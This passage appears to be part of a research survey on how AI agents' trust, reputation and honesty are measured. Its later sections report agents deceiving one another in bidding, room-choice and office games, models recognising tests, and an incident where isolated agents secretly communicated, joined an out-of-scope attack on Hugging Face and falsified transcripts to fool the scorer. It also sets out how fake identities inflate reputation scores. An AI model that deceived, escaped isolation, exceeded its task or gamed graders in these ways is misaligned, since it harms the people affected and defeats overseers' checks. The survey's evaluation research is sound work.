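The timing of failures also affected Claude Sonnet 4.6, which aimed 57% of its later checks at the teammate responsible after two failures in a row, but 24% when the two failures came four games apart. Chen ran each of these conditions only ten times, and the condition with a reliable teammate five times, so small differences between models mean little.

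### Too much trust and too little

Less checking is better only if the teammate deserves it. The aim is calibrated trust, and an agent can miss it in both directions.

Suppose checking a peer's answer costs 1 and always finds an error, while relying on a wrong answer costs 20. If the peer is right with probability *q*, relying on it costs 20(1 − *q*) on average, so checking is worthwhile only if *q* is below 95%. Now give an agent two peers, one right 99% of the time and the other 80%, and let it work with each equally often:

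| Policy | Cost with the 99% peer | Cost with the 80% peer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never check | 0.2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Always check | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Check only the 80% peer | 0.2 | 1 | 0.6 |

Too much trust loses 1.5 per task compared with the best policy, and too little loses 0.4. If the penalty for a wrong answer were only 2, never checking would be the best of the three policies and always checking the worst. An evaluator should therefore report the two losses separately, so readers can apply their own penalties.

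If the agent states its trust as a probability, the evaluator can also score it directly. Write *tᵢ* for the stated probability that a counterpart will come through on occasion *i*, and *oᵢ* for what happened (1 if it did, 0 if not). Two standard measures are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (t_i - o_i), \qquad \text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i (t_i - o_i)^2.$$

A positive bias means too much trust on average, and a negative one too little. An agent can have no bias on average and still fail to tell its peers apart, as it does if it gives both peers in the example 89.5%. The Brier score penalises this agent only slightly, with an expected score of 0.094 compared with 0.085 for an agent that states the true 99% and 80%. In the cost table, the same mistake leads the agent to check both peers, which raises its costs from 0.6 to 1.

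An agent also can't know more about a peer than its evidence supports. If it starts out treating every level of reliability as equally likely and then sees the peer answer five out of five questions correctly, it should give the next answer a 6/7 chance of being correct, or about 86%. That estimate isn't unduly suspicious, even if the evaluator scripted the peer to be right every time.

The studies above mostly test whether agents rank their counterparts correctly, which is easier than giving calibrated scores. In one of Sarker and colleagues' conditions, Grok gave the saboteur the lowest score in about 75% of assessments, but its scores for the saboteur averaged 0.62, well above the neutral 0.5. The scores don't represent the probability of any particular event, so it is hard to say how wrong 0.62 is.

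Chen's results come closer to separating the two kinds of loss, because the game has a different death for each. Agents die at random when nobody commits to a password, and volunteers die when they commit to a wrong one. Multiplying each cause's share of deaths by the death rate in games where the teammate sometimes failed gives:

| Model | Checks per game | Deaths from indecision, per 100 agents | Deaths from a wrong password, per 100 agents |
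|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 1.87 | 10.6 | 5.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.71 | 12.3 | 4.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.75 | 13.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 2.91 | 19.9 | 5.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.31 | 21.6 | 4.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5.61 | 55.6 | 0.6 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash's agents almost never died from a wrong password, but more than half died because nobody volunteered. Chen argues that requiring agents to check each other as much as possible is therefore not a safety policy. That holds wherever delay does harm, but this game makes delay unusually deadly by killing an agent in every round without a volunteer. In a hospital pharmacy, where a second check takes a minute and an error can kill, the most suspicious model might do best. Causes of death also measure trust only approximately, since an agent may give a wrong password because it made an arithmetic mistake.

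### Looking inside the model

Behaviour can have many causes besides trust, so it would be useful to measure trust directly from a model's internal state. *Evaluating LLM Alignment With Human Trust Models* (Debnath, Cranefield and colleagues, 2026) takes a first step towards this with GPT-J-6B, an old open model with 6 billion parameters.

The researchers had GPT-4o write 100 one-line stories in which an office worker called Katherine trusts her colleague Alice, and 100 in which she doesn't. They fed the stories to GPT-J, averaged its activations over each set and subtracted one average from the other. This gave them a vector, a list of 4,096 numbers, that represents "trust". They made vectors for related concepts such as competence and honesty in the same way, then used cosine similarity to measure how closely the direction of each matched that of the trust vector. A cosine similarity of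 1 means the same direction, 0 means no relation and −1 means opposite directions.

The researchers used this to compare five human theories of trust by averaging the similarities of the concepts in each. Castelfranchi's theory, which treats trust as a set of beliefs about a partner's competence, willingness and predictability, scored highest at 0.73, followed by Marsh's at 0.70. This ranking is fragile, because leaving one concept, "expectation", off Marsh's list would have raised his theory's average to about 0.76 and put it first.

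Two results conflict with the theories. Mayer's theory makes benevolence and willingness to take a risk for the other person part of trust, but their similarities with trust were −0.14 and −0.85. Cooperation, which is fairly close to benevolence in meaning, had a similarity of 0.90. GPT-J may represent trust differently from how Mayer describes it, or the wording of the stories may have caused the conflict.

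The study doesn't yet show how much one agent trusts another. The stories are about two people, GPT-J never interacts with a counterpart, and the researchers don't test whether the pattern predicts anything the model does. They also acknowledge that one model and fixed stories can't show how trust changes during a conversation. A useful next step would be to record the pattern while an agent plays the investment game and test whether it predicts how much the agent sends. Even then, outsiders could use the method only on models whose internal activations they can access.

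### Should models fill in human trust scales?

Human questionnaires are a reasonable choice because psychologists have spent decades testing them, they cost almost nothing to run, and the same questions allow comparisons between models and people. They can also separate aspects of trust that a sum of money combines into one figure. For instance, an agent might find a counterpart entirely predictable but have no faith in it, because it always cheats.

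But psychologists tested these scales on people, and the results don't carry over to models. Rempel's scale asks about past experience, feelings and a shared future, none of which exists between two copies of a model that have exchanged three messages. Buyl and colleagues also presented the questions as coming from the trustee, so the model had to give its rating to the partner it was rating. They suspect that the high scores come largely from sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell others what they want to hear. A neutral third party could test this by asking the same questions in private.

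The three parts of the scale gave consistent results, but a model that flatters its partner would also answer consistently. The better test is whether the answers predict what the model does when it could lose something by trusting. Glaeser and colleagues' results show that such answers can fail to predict behaviour even in people.

A questionnaire written for agents could ask about specific events instead. Before each round, an evaluator could ask the agent how likely its counterpart is to return more than a third of the money, or to give a correct answer next. The agent doesn't need feelings or a long relationship to make these estimates, and the evaluator can score them against what the counterpart then does.

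## Reputation and credentials as evidence of trustworthiness

An agent can estimate how likely a counterpart is to keep its word if the two have dealt with each other before. With a stranger, it needs other evidence, which Hu and Rong (2025), in *Inter-Agent Trust Models*, sort into six kinds. Suppose a small company is thinking of hiring an unknown agent to do its bookkeeping:

| Evidence | Example | Main weakness |
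|---|---|---|
| The agent's own claims | Its profile lists tax returns as a skill | Nobody has checked them |
| Credentials | An accountancy body has signed a certificate for it | They may be out of date or cover a different skill |
| Past ratings | Earlier customers reviewed it | Reviews can be fake, and newcomers have none |
| Money at stake | It loses a deposit if it cheats | Somebody has to detect and prove the cheating |
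| Proof of what ran | Secure hardware certifies which program processed the accounts | The program itself may be bad |
| Limits on its actions | It can read the accounts but can't make payments | It can still do harm within the limits |

Limits differ from the rest because they reveal nothing about the agent. They only reduce the damage a bad one can do.

A deposit deters cheating only if it is large enough. Suppose an agent would gain €200 by cheating, which it would keep even if caught, and the company would catch it 30% of the time. With a deposit of €500, the expected loss is €150, which is less than the gain, so cheating still pays. The deposit would have to exceed about €667 to deter it.

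Hu and Rong conclude that no single kind of evidence is enough, and that agents should demand more evidence as the possible harm grows. Looking up public information would need only claims, a small payment would need a signed instruction and a small deposit, and a large payment would need proofs as well. They propose this design but don't test it.

### What the agent protocols carry

Agent2Agent (A2A), originally from Google, lets agents from different companies find and message each other. The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), from Google, PayPal and others, covers purchases that agents make for people. Ethereum's *ERC-8004* sets out how to record agents' identities, ratings and independent checks on a blockchain, a public ledger shared by many computers. ERC-8004 was still a draft in June 2026, according to *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* (2026), although people already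 use parts of it.

| Evidence | A2A | AP2 | ERC-8004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own claims | Agent Card | Partly, through lists of approved participants | Registration file |
| Credentials | Login credentials, optional signature on the card | Signed authorisations | Identity on the blockchain, optional outside credentials |
| Past ratings | No | No | Yes |
| Money at stake | No | No | Specified, as part of independent checks |
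| Proof of what ran | No | Only proof that the customer authorised the purchase | Specified, as part of independent checks |
| Limits on actions | Left to each operator | Agents don't handle sensitive payment details | Only where a blockchain program controls the action |

An Agent Card is a file in which an agent describes itself. It must list the agent's name and skills, but a signature is optional, as specification.website's *A2A agent cards* explains. A valid signature shows who published the card and that nobody has changed it since, but the listed skills may still be invented. Each operator also has to decide which signers to accept, according to *A2A Protocol 1.0 at the Gateway*, a software vendor's blog post.

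Credentials are harder to check when a hired agent passes the work to another agent. *A2A Trust* (2026), an individual proposal submitted to the Internet's main standards body, claims that no current standard fully covers where the agents in such a chain come from. Another proposal, Ethereum's *ERC-8107*, would let agents vouch for or refuse to rely on each other.

### Turning a record into a score

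Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, give a simple way to turn ratings into a score. If an agent has kept *r* promises and broken *s*, its score is

$$\frac{r + 1}{r + s + 2}.$$

This score estimates the chance that the agent will keep its next promise, using the same rule that gave 6/7 for a peer with five correct answers out of five. An agent with no record scores 0.5. An agent that has kept eight promises and broken two scores 9/12, or 0.75. One that has kept one and broken five scores 2/8, or 0.25.

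Agents can change, so Jøsang and Ismail also reduce the weight of old ratings, multiplying it by a factor between 0 and 1 each time a new rating arrives. If an agent keeps 20 promises and then breaks five in a row, its ordinary score is still 0.78, but a factor of 0.8 lowers it to 0.38. But that factor also keeps the weight of the whole record from exceeding that of five new ratings, so even an agent that has never broken a promise can't score above 0.86.

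### New names and false praise

The agent with a score of 0.25 can return to 0.5 by registering under a new name. Under this formula, any agent that has broken more promises than it has kept can raise its score the same way.

An agent can raise its new name's score further by inventing customers. If ten false identities each report one kept promise, the new name scores 11/12, or 0.92. Ten false complaints from such identities would lower an honest competitor's score from 0.75 to 0.41.

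Jøsang and Ismail's remedy is to count a review for less if the reviewer has a poor record or none. Suppose the reviewer has *R* good ratings and *S* bad ones, and reports *r* promises kept and *s* broken. The kept promises then count as

$$r' = \frac{2Rr}{(S + 2)(r + s + 2) + 2R}.$$

A reviewer with no good ratings has *R* = 0, so its praise has no weight. But false identities can review each other. If eleven of them each praise the other ten once, each gets ten good ratings. A review from any of them then counts as 0.77 of a kept promise, and ten such reviews still give a new agent a score of 0.90.

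Jøsang and Ismail mention three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, which they had earned by praising each other and making some honest sales first. Agents could avoid being misled by such mutual praise if they counted only reviewers they had dealt with themselves, but they would then have to ignore nearly all reviews of strangers, which are the reviews they need most.

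### The price of distrusting newcomers

If anyone can get a new name for free, distrusting every newcomer is a sensible precaution. A customer might require a beta score of at least 0.9. An honest new agent would then have to keep eight promises to less demanding customers before it qualified.

Friedman and Resnick (2001), in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, calculate how much players lose when they distrust newcomers. In their model, a large group of players meets in random pairs each round to play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators earn 1 point each and two defectors earn nothing. If only one defects, the defector gains 2 points and the other loses 1. After each round, a share *α* of the players leaves and newcomers replace them. Everyone can see the record of past play under each name.

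If players have permanent names, they can cooperate with newcomers and punish anyone who defected in the previous round, so nearly everyone earns 1 point per round. This fails if players can freely take new names, because a defector can return as a newcomer. The players could instead all stop cooperating after any defection, but then one mistake or one malicious player would end cooperation for everyone.

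What does work is for newcomers to "pay their dues". Established players defect against them some of the time, while the newcomers cooperate anyway. Each time this happens, the pair earns 1 point in total instead of 2. In the 1999 version of the paper, Friedman and Resnick prove that no other stable arrangement does noticeably better in a large group where players occasionally make mistakes. The average payoff per round is about

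$$1 - \frac{\alpha}{2 - \alpha}.$$

If 10% of players leave each round, the group earns about 5% less with free names than it would with full cooperation. If 20% leave, the loss is about 11%. The proof covers only cases where fewer than 30% leave each round, so the size of the loss is unclear for a platform where most agents last for one or two jobs.

An entry fee would also discourage people from starting over under a new name, but a fee high enough to deter rich cheats may keep out honest players who can't afford it. Friedman and Resnick prefer to give each person one permanent pseudonym per marketplace. Cryptography would stop even the issuer from learning which pseudonym belongs to whom. For AI agents, the pseudonym would have to go to the owner, because one owner can start thousands of agents.

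### A registry full of doubtful reviews

ERC-8004 shows what can happen when names are easy to get and reviewers don't have to prove that they were customers. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected its records from three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They found 173,473 registered agents, but only 3% to 15% on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service. They also found no working version of the part meant for independent checks.

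| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviews with no evidence of a payment or task | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Reviewers flagged as likely false identities | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no reviews left after removing flagged ones | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |
| Median cost of posting a review | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |

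Xiong and colleagues flagged reviewers whose accounts were first funded from the same source. This doesn't prove that the accounts had the same owner, since a platform may fund many unrelated customers, so the percentages could be too high. But the researchers also found groups that went from agent to agent posting the same scores and labels, which looks automated.

Among agents that also had other reviews, the flagged reviews raised the median score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by about 9 on BNB Smart Chain.

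ERC-8004's built-in summary of an agent's reviews is a plain average, and reviewers can enter almost any number. The registry holds ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100 and revenue in dollars, with no standard scale. The most-reviewed agent had 1,552 reviews averaging 99.9, and a single review of about −155,000 would bring the average to zero.

The beta score would prevent this by counting each review as at most one promise kept or broken. If all 1,552 reviews counted as kept promises, an attacker would need 1,552 false complaints, which would cost about $4 at Base's prices, to lower the agent's score to 0.5.

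The designers of ERC-8004 expected false reviews. In the specification, they tell users to choose which reviewers to count and leave better scoring to outside services. The study shows that the raw reviews are poor evidence, though a good filter might still find some useful ones. It doesn't establish whether false scores have cost anyone money.

### When a good record doesn't carry over

Even honest reviews can mislead if the next job is different, since an agent that translates contracts well may know nothing about tax. Elo ratings account for the opponent's strength, but the basic beta score doesn't account for how hard a job was. An agent can therefore build a good record by accepting only simple, low-risk tasks, as *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) points out.

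Separate scores for each kind of task would help, but an agent would then have no reputation whenever it tried a new kind. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) proposes a compromise in which an agent's starting reputation in a new field depends on its deposit and its reputation in similar fields.

Higher stakes are a more serious problem because they increase what the agent can gain by cheating. Suppose an agent keeps 98 promises worth €1 each and then steals a €5,000 payment. Its score falls only from 0.99 to 0.98.

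Jøsang and Ismail allow ratings to count in proportion to the transaction's value. If every €100 counts as one promise, the agent scores 0.66 before the theft, not far above a newcomer's score, and 0.04 after it. The weighting doesn't prevent the theft, but it lets the buyer see how little money the agent has handled so far.

A developer can also replace the model behind an agent and keep the name. If the old version kept all of its 200 promises and the new one breaks 10 of its first 20, the combined score is 0.95, while the new version alone would score 0.5. Hu and Rong recommend putting an agent on probation after a major update or a change of owner. But this gives developers a reason to hide updates, since announcing one means losing the benefit of the old record. Proof of which model ran would make the rule easier to enforce.

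Under ERC-8004, an agent's owner can sell the agent's identity. The reviews belong to the identity, so a buyer can get a good record without having earned it.

### Experiments with reputation

In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested whether gossip can make self-interested language-model agents cooperate. In their donation game, a donor can give up an amount *c* so that its partner gains a larger amount *b*. Each agent then switches roles and moves to a new partner, and no pair meets twice. After each decision, the recipient posts a public message about the donor in one of five tones, some more critical than others.

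Helping a stranger makes sense here only if it brings help from others later. Suppose a payoff in the next round is worth *γ* times as much as one now. If future donors help only those who have helped, giving pays when

$$\gamma b \geq c.$$

The game must also have no known last round. If players know which round is last, they have no reason to help in that round, so they have no reason to help in the one before it either, and so on back to the start.

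Without gossip, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Llama 4 Maverick never helped, while Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite helped 8% of the time and GPT-4o mini 36%. A purely self-interested agent should never help without gossip, so the higher rates reflect poorer strategy. Reasoning models adjusted their behavior more closely to whether a good reputation would benefit them.

Zhu and colleagues report that gossip consistently increased cooperation in their tests, which used eight models and included a simulated market. Agents recognised persistent defectors and gradually stopped helping them. False gossip did limited harm because agents could compare it with their own experience.

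These agents had much better evidence than ERC-8004 offers, because each message came from an agent that had seen what happened. The basic donation game also has a fixed set of players, so it can't show whether cooperation would last if defectors could return under new names.

Reputation can also determine who deals with whom. In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025), language-model agents strengthen their ties to partners with good reputations and cut ties to those with bad ones. The paper reports that this prevented cooperation from collapsing.

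*Deliberative Curation* (2026) uses the beta score to decide how much each agent's vote counts in a shared knowledge base. The paper tests this only in simulation. Every agent keeps a minimum vote, which protects newcomers but would also give each false identity some influence unless something else limits registration.

Accurate reputation scores may not improve results. In Sarker and colleagues' negotiations, agents identified the saboteur but didn't reach significantly more deals without instructions on how to use the scores. A more realistic experiment would let agents pay a set price for new names and invented reviewers. Varying that price would show how expensive false identities must be before reputation starts to reduce fraud.

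## Whether test behaviour carries over to real use

People want to know how an agent will treat customers, colleagues and other companies' agents, but evaluators usually observe it in a game or a simulation. Its behaviour there may be a poor guide to real use, just as a good record on small jobs may be a poor guide to how it will handle a large one.

### Could it deceive, or would it?

Werewolf tests only whether an agent can deceive, because its rules call for lying. To measure how inclined an agent is to deceive, evaluators have to give it a reason and an opportunity to do so without telling it to. *Evolving Deception* (2026) runs the same 50 bidding scenarios under two instructions, one that allows deception and one that doesn't mention it. A model that deceives only when allowed to is able to deceive but much less inclined to.

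*Four Bridges* (Casey, Simeone and colleagues, 2026) assigns no agent the role of liar. Four agents choose among four rooms, three with food and one "death room". An agent alone in a food room gets 2 points, two agents sharing one get 1 point each, and three or more get nothing. An agent that chooses the death room loses a point. Only one agent, the informed agent, knows which room is the death room.

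If everyone avoids the death room, the group can score at most 6 points, an average of 1.5 each. If one uninformed agent enters it and the other three spread out, the group scores only 5, but the informed agent gets 2. So the informed agent can expect to gain about half a point by keeping its secret.

Eight models each played the informed agent in 49 games. They deceived in 73% of games overall, with rates from 6% for GPT-5.6 Terra to 100% for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly enough to include silence. Grok 4.6 mostly kept quiet or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room, while Claude Opus 5 proposed the death room to another agent in 90% of games. A narrower definition could give these two models very different deception rates.

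The rates also depend heavily on the prompt. When the researchers told all four agents that one of them knew which room was the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. The models may give no weight to harm to the other agents, or they may treat deaths in a video game as fictional.

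*Trilemma* (Taraz, Kumar and Abdelnabi, 2026) uses a more ordinary setting, in which personal agents for four employees divide up a team's work on Slack. Two of the employees, Alice and Carol, have privately told colleagues that they avoid Bob because he harassed them, but one of them has to take a task with him. Other agents keep asking for reasons. Alice's agent can't be honest, keep her secret and get her the other task all at once.

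Of 140 agents built on open-weight models, 135 tried to avoid Bob. Although none had been told to deceive, 41 of these made false claims, and another 66 misled their colleagues by presenting a true but minor consideration as the real reason.

Stricter confidentiality instructions cut the share of agents that revealed the wish to avoid Bob from 71% to 29% and then to 1%. But the share that deceived nobody fell from 38% to about 20%, which a test of privacy alone would have missed.

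In a variation of the main test, a colleague offers Alice's agent a meeting that clashes with Bob's, which gives it a ready-made excuse. GPT-5.6 Sol presented this movable meeting as a fixed obstacle in 8 of 10 runs, although 11 of its 20 agents had made no deceptive statement in the main test. Kimi K3 used the excuse in only 2 of 10 runs, even though all of its agents had deceived in the main test.

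The variation also had stricter confidentiality instructions, which may explain part of GPT-5.6 Sol's change. But results that differ this much between two versions of the same office dispute are a poor guide to what a model would do in a real office. Taraz and colleagues make the same point and don't claim to have measured any model's general propensity to deceive.

### What the existing tests cover

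A student surveyed 32 papers on multi-agent evaluations of language models for a college class and posted the results on an online forum. Of these, 26 measured miscoordination and only 5 measured collusion, though a paper could count towards more than one category. All five used party games, such as Avalon, Werewolf and word-guessing games. Players in these games are supposed to conspire, so the results are weak evidence of whether agents would collude in a market.

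The student took the first 500 results of a Google Scholar search, had OpenAI's o1 model screen them, and reviewed the 85 papers it kept, plus three found through references and colleagues. A manual check of 30 papers found none that o1 had wrongly rejected, but a check that small could easily miss errors. The survey's references end in 2025, so it leaves out newer work such as the *Colosseum* audit. The exact counts are therefore uncertain, but the shortage of realistic collusion tests was probably real.

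### Models that play the customer

In τ-bench and similar tests, a language model plays the customer, and its behaviour affects the agent's score, as any counterpart's does. Three papers from 2026 measure this effect by keeping the agent fixed and changing the customer.

*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o as the agent. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5.2, and *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) used GPT-5.5.

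| Agent | Tasks | Success with simulated customers | Success with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 115 retail | 67.0% to 75.9%, four models | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 18 retail | 50% | 45.2%, US participants |
| GPT-5.2 | 165 airline and retail | Up to 77.8%, 31 models | 63.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 375 in four fields | 64.4% to 79.6%, seven models | Not tested |

The 45.2% isn't comparable with the 67.0% to 75.9% in the row above, because Seshadri and colleagues gave people a harder selection of tasks. They chose 18 tasks on which GPT-4o's success rate with a simulated customer averaged 50%, so the overall gap between people and the simulation was only about 5 points.

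That gap is small because larger errors in opposite directions offset each other. On tasks where the agent had always failed with the simulated customer, it succeeded 30.8% of the time with people. On tasks where it had succeeded 60% of the time with the simulated customer, it succeeded 39.0% of the time with people. Part of the first difference would appear even if the customer were still simulated, since an agent that fails a task five times in a row may well succeed on the sixth attempt. But that doesn't explain the drop on the easier tasks.

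The agent also succeeded more often for speakers of Standard American English (50.6% of tasks) than for speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.4%). Testing with a single simulated customer can't reveal such a difference.

Zhou and colleagues found that simulated customers were too cooperative. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its turns were three words or fewer, compared with 29% for people, and it was polite about three times as often. In one example, GPT-4o took three turns to return an air purifier, while a person took eight, giving details only when the agent asked for them. Prompting a simulated customer to behave more like a person made some habits more realistic but lowered its overall similarity score from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100.

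People also disagreed with the automatic scorer. They considered the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations the scorer marked as failures, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in a third of those it marked as successes. A customer may not notice that an agent has changed the wrong booking, so the scorer could be right in some of these cases.

A success rate can stay the same while the test becomes easier. Jain and Sandhu checked whether simulated customers followed their own instructions and found that they broke them in 24.4% of successful conversations. Most often, the customer gave information before the agent asked for it, such as opening with a name and phone number. This hardly changed how often the agent succeeded, but the agent made about one fewer tool call per successful conversation because it had less to find out.

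The two studies that included people each tested only one agent with them, so it remains unknown whether simulated customers rank agents in the right order. Zhou and colleagues suggest using simulated customers to compare agents broadly, then having people repeat a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking holds. This is much cheaper than using people throughout.

### When an agent suspects a test

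An agent may behave differently if it thinks it is in a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a method, tried on six models, that uses a model's internal activations to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. Given one prompt of each kind, the method would pick out the test more than 70% of the time. This shows that the models represent the difference, but not that they act on it.

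*EvalDetectBench* (2026) points out that the error could go either way. A model may behave well because someone is watching, or badly because it thinks nothing it does will have consequences. Write *q* for the share of runs in which the agent believes it is in a test. If it deceives at rate *d*₁ in those runs and *d*₀ in the others, the evaluator sees

$$D = q\,d_1 + (1 - q)\,d_0.$$

Suppose the agent suspects a test in 60% of runs. If it never deceives in those runs, a measured deception rate of 10% means it deceives 25% of the time when it believes the situation is real. If it instead treats tests as harmless games and deceives in half of the runs where it suspects one, the measured rate would be 34% even if it deceived only 10% of the time when it believed the situation was real.

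*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) summarises mixed evidence on how much models' awareness of being tested changes their behaviour. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) found that strengthening or weakening a model's internal sense of being tested changed its behaviour, in different directions for different models. Knecht and colleagues (2026) found that adding or removing models' written remarks about being tested had at most a small effect on their answers.

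*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that recognising a test, acting on that recognition and controlling it are separate abilities. A high recognition rate therefore doesn't prove that a result is wrong, but it can make the result unusable. The paper mentions an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

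There is less evidence from multi-agent tests. Taraz and colleagues report that some of their models often remarked that they might be in a test, and that this didn't suppress deception. Suspecting a test could have encouraged deception, though, so the rates may still differ from those in real offices. They also cite a UK AI Security Institute report on agents that kept reasoning that they might be in a simulation while acting on the real internet. An agent that makes this mistake may carry its test behaviour, including any bad behaviour, into real use.

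Testing agents in groups makes the problem worse, because an agent that suspects a test can tell the others. If each of four agents has an independent 30% chance of suspecting a test, at least one will do so in 76% of episodes. Once it mentions this in a shared channel, the group's honesty or cooperation may reflect the agents' belief that they are being tested.

Evaluators can at least measure whether a model recognises that it is being tested, as well as how it behaves. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) records both whether models say unprompted that they suspect a test and whether they recognise one when asked. Comparing suspicious and unsuspicious runs doesn't isolate the effect of suspicion, because the scenarios that look most artificial may also give the model the strongest incentive to misbehave. A better test would change only the details that make a scenario look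 artificial, while keeping the incentives the same.

### A test that became multi-agent by accident

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another on a set of hacking tasks. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 of the agents found a way to communicate and exchanged over 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Two of the investigators work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third works for Redwood Research.

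OpenAI had planned a single-agent evaluation, so its success rate should have measured what one agent can do alone. It no longer measured that once the agents shared information. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to find out something useful for the others, so an agent could fail because it was helping the group. The investigators judge that the agents together reached milestones that one agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone.

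The number of agents also became misleading as a sample size. By the formula for correlated games, 1,200 results with a correlation of only 0.1 between them carry about as much information as ten independent ones. (The 0.1 is an illustration, as nobody has published the actual figure.)

What each agent was inclined to do also depended on the other agents. Of the 533 agents active on the message board during the attack, over 90% quickly joined in, even though they recognised that it was out of scope and unethical. That rate may not hold for agents in general, because those that found the board had usually been looking for a way to cheat, often because OpenAI had mistakenly given them impossible tasks. But testing each agent alone would not have shown how readily they follow a group.

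Wijk and colleagues found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, always on a small scale. In the cases the investigators saw, the agents' stated aim was to fool the automatic scorer, not people. An evaluator who relies on transcripts needs a second record that the agents can't alter.

The investigation also had limits. The three spent a total of six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from the report. They state that the report notes any important removal.

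Other evaluators should test whether runs are isolated instead of assuming it. They could give each run a unique, meaningless string and check that it never appears in another run. They could also repeat part of the evaluation with one agent running at a time. If the success rate drops, the agents may have been helping each other.

### Comparing tests with real use

The customer studies come closest to comparing tests with real use, but their participants were playing a role and had no refund at stake. Project Deal and Project Swap used real goods, but the participants were colleagues who knew they were in an experiment. Incidents are evidence from real use, but they don't show how often problems occur. In August 2026, for example, a user asked his agent whether it could move him up the waiting list for a gym class, and it cancelled another member's booking. Taraz and colleagues, who recount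 the case, note that it is an exception. The largest incidents of the year involved agents that already had an adversarial task, such as hacking.

It seems that nobody has yet measured how honest or cooperative a set of agents is in a multi-agent test and then measured the same agents in ordinary use. A good study of this kind would need:

- the same model versions and harnesses in both places
- one definition of the behaviour, applied by scorers who don't know which records come from the test
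- counterparts in the test that resemble those the agents meet in practice
- a count of the occasions on which an agent could have gained by deceiving, as well as those on which it did
- predictions that the researchers publish before they see the field data

How often agents have an occasion to deceive matters because tests create such occasions deliberately. Every game of Four Bridges gives the informed agent a reason to deceive. If a comparable situation came up in one of every 500 real dealings, and agents behaved exactly as they did in the game, the 73% rate would become about 0.15% of all dealings. A low rate in real use could therefore be consistent with a high rate in the test.

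Such a study would also have to be large. If a behaviour occurs once in 1,000 dealings, researchers need about 3,000 dealings per agent to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and many more to estimate its rate. They also need many agents, because with only eight, the correlation between test and field results would have to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant. Companies that run agents for customers have enough records, but they would need their customers' permission to share them, and few have an obvious reason to publish how often their agents deceive people.
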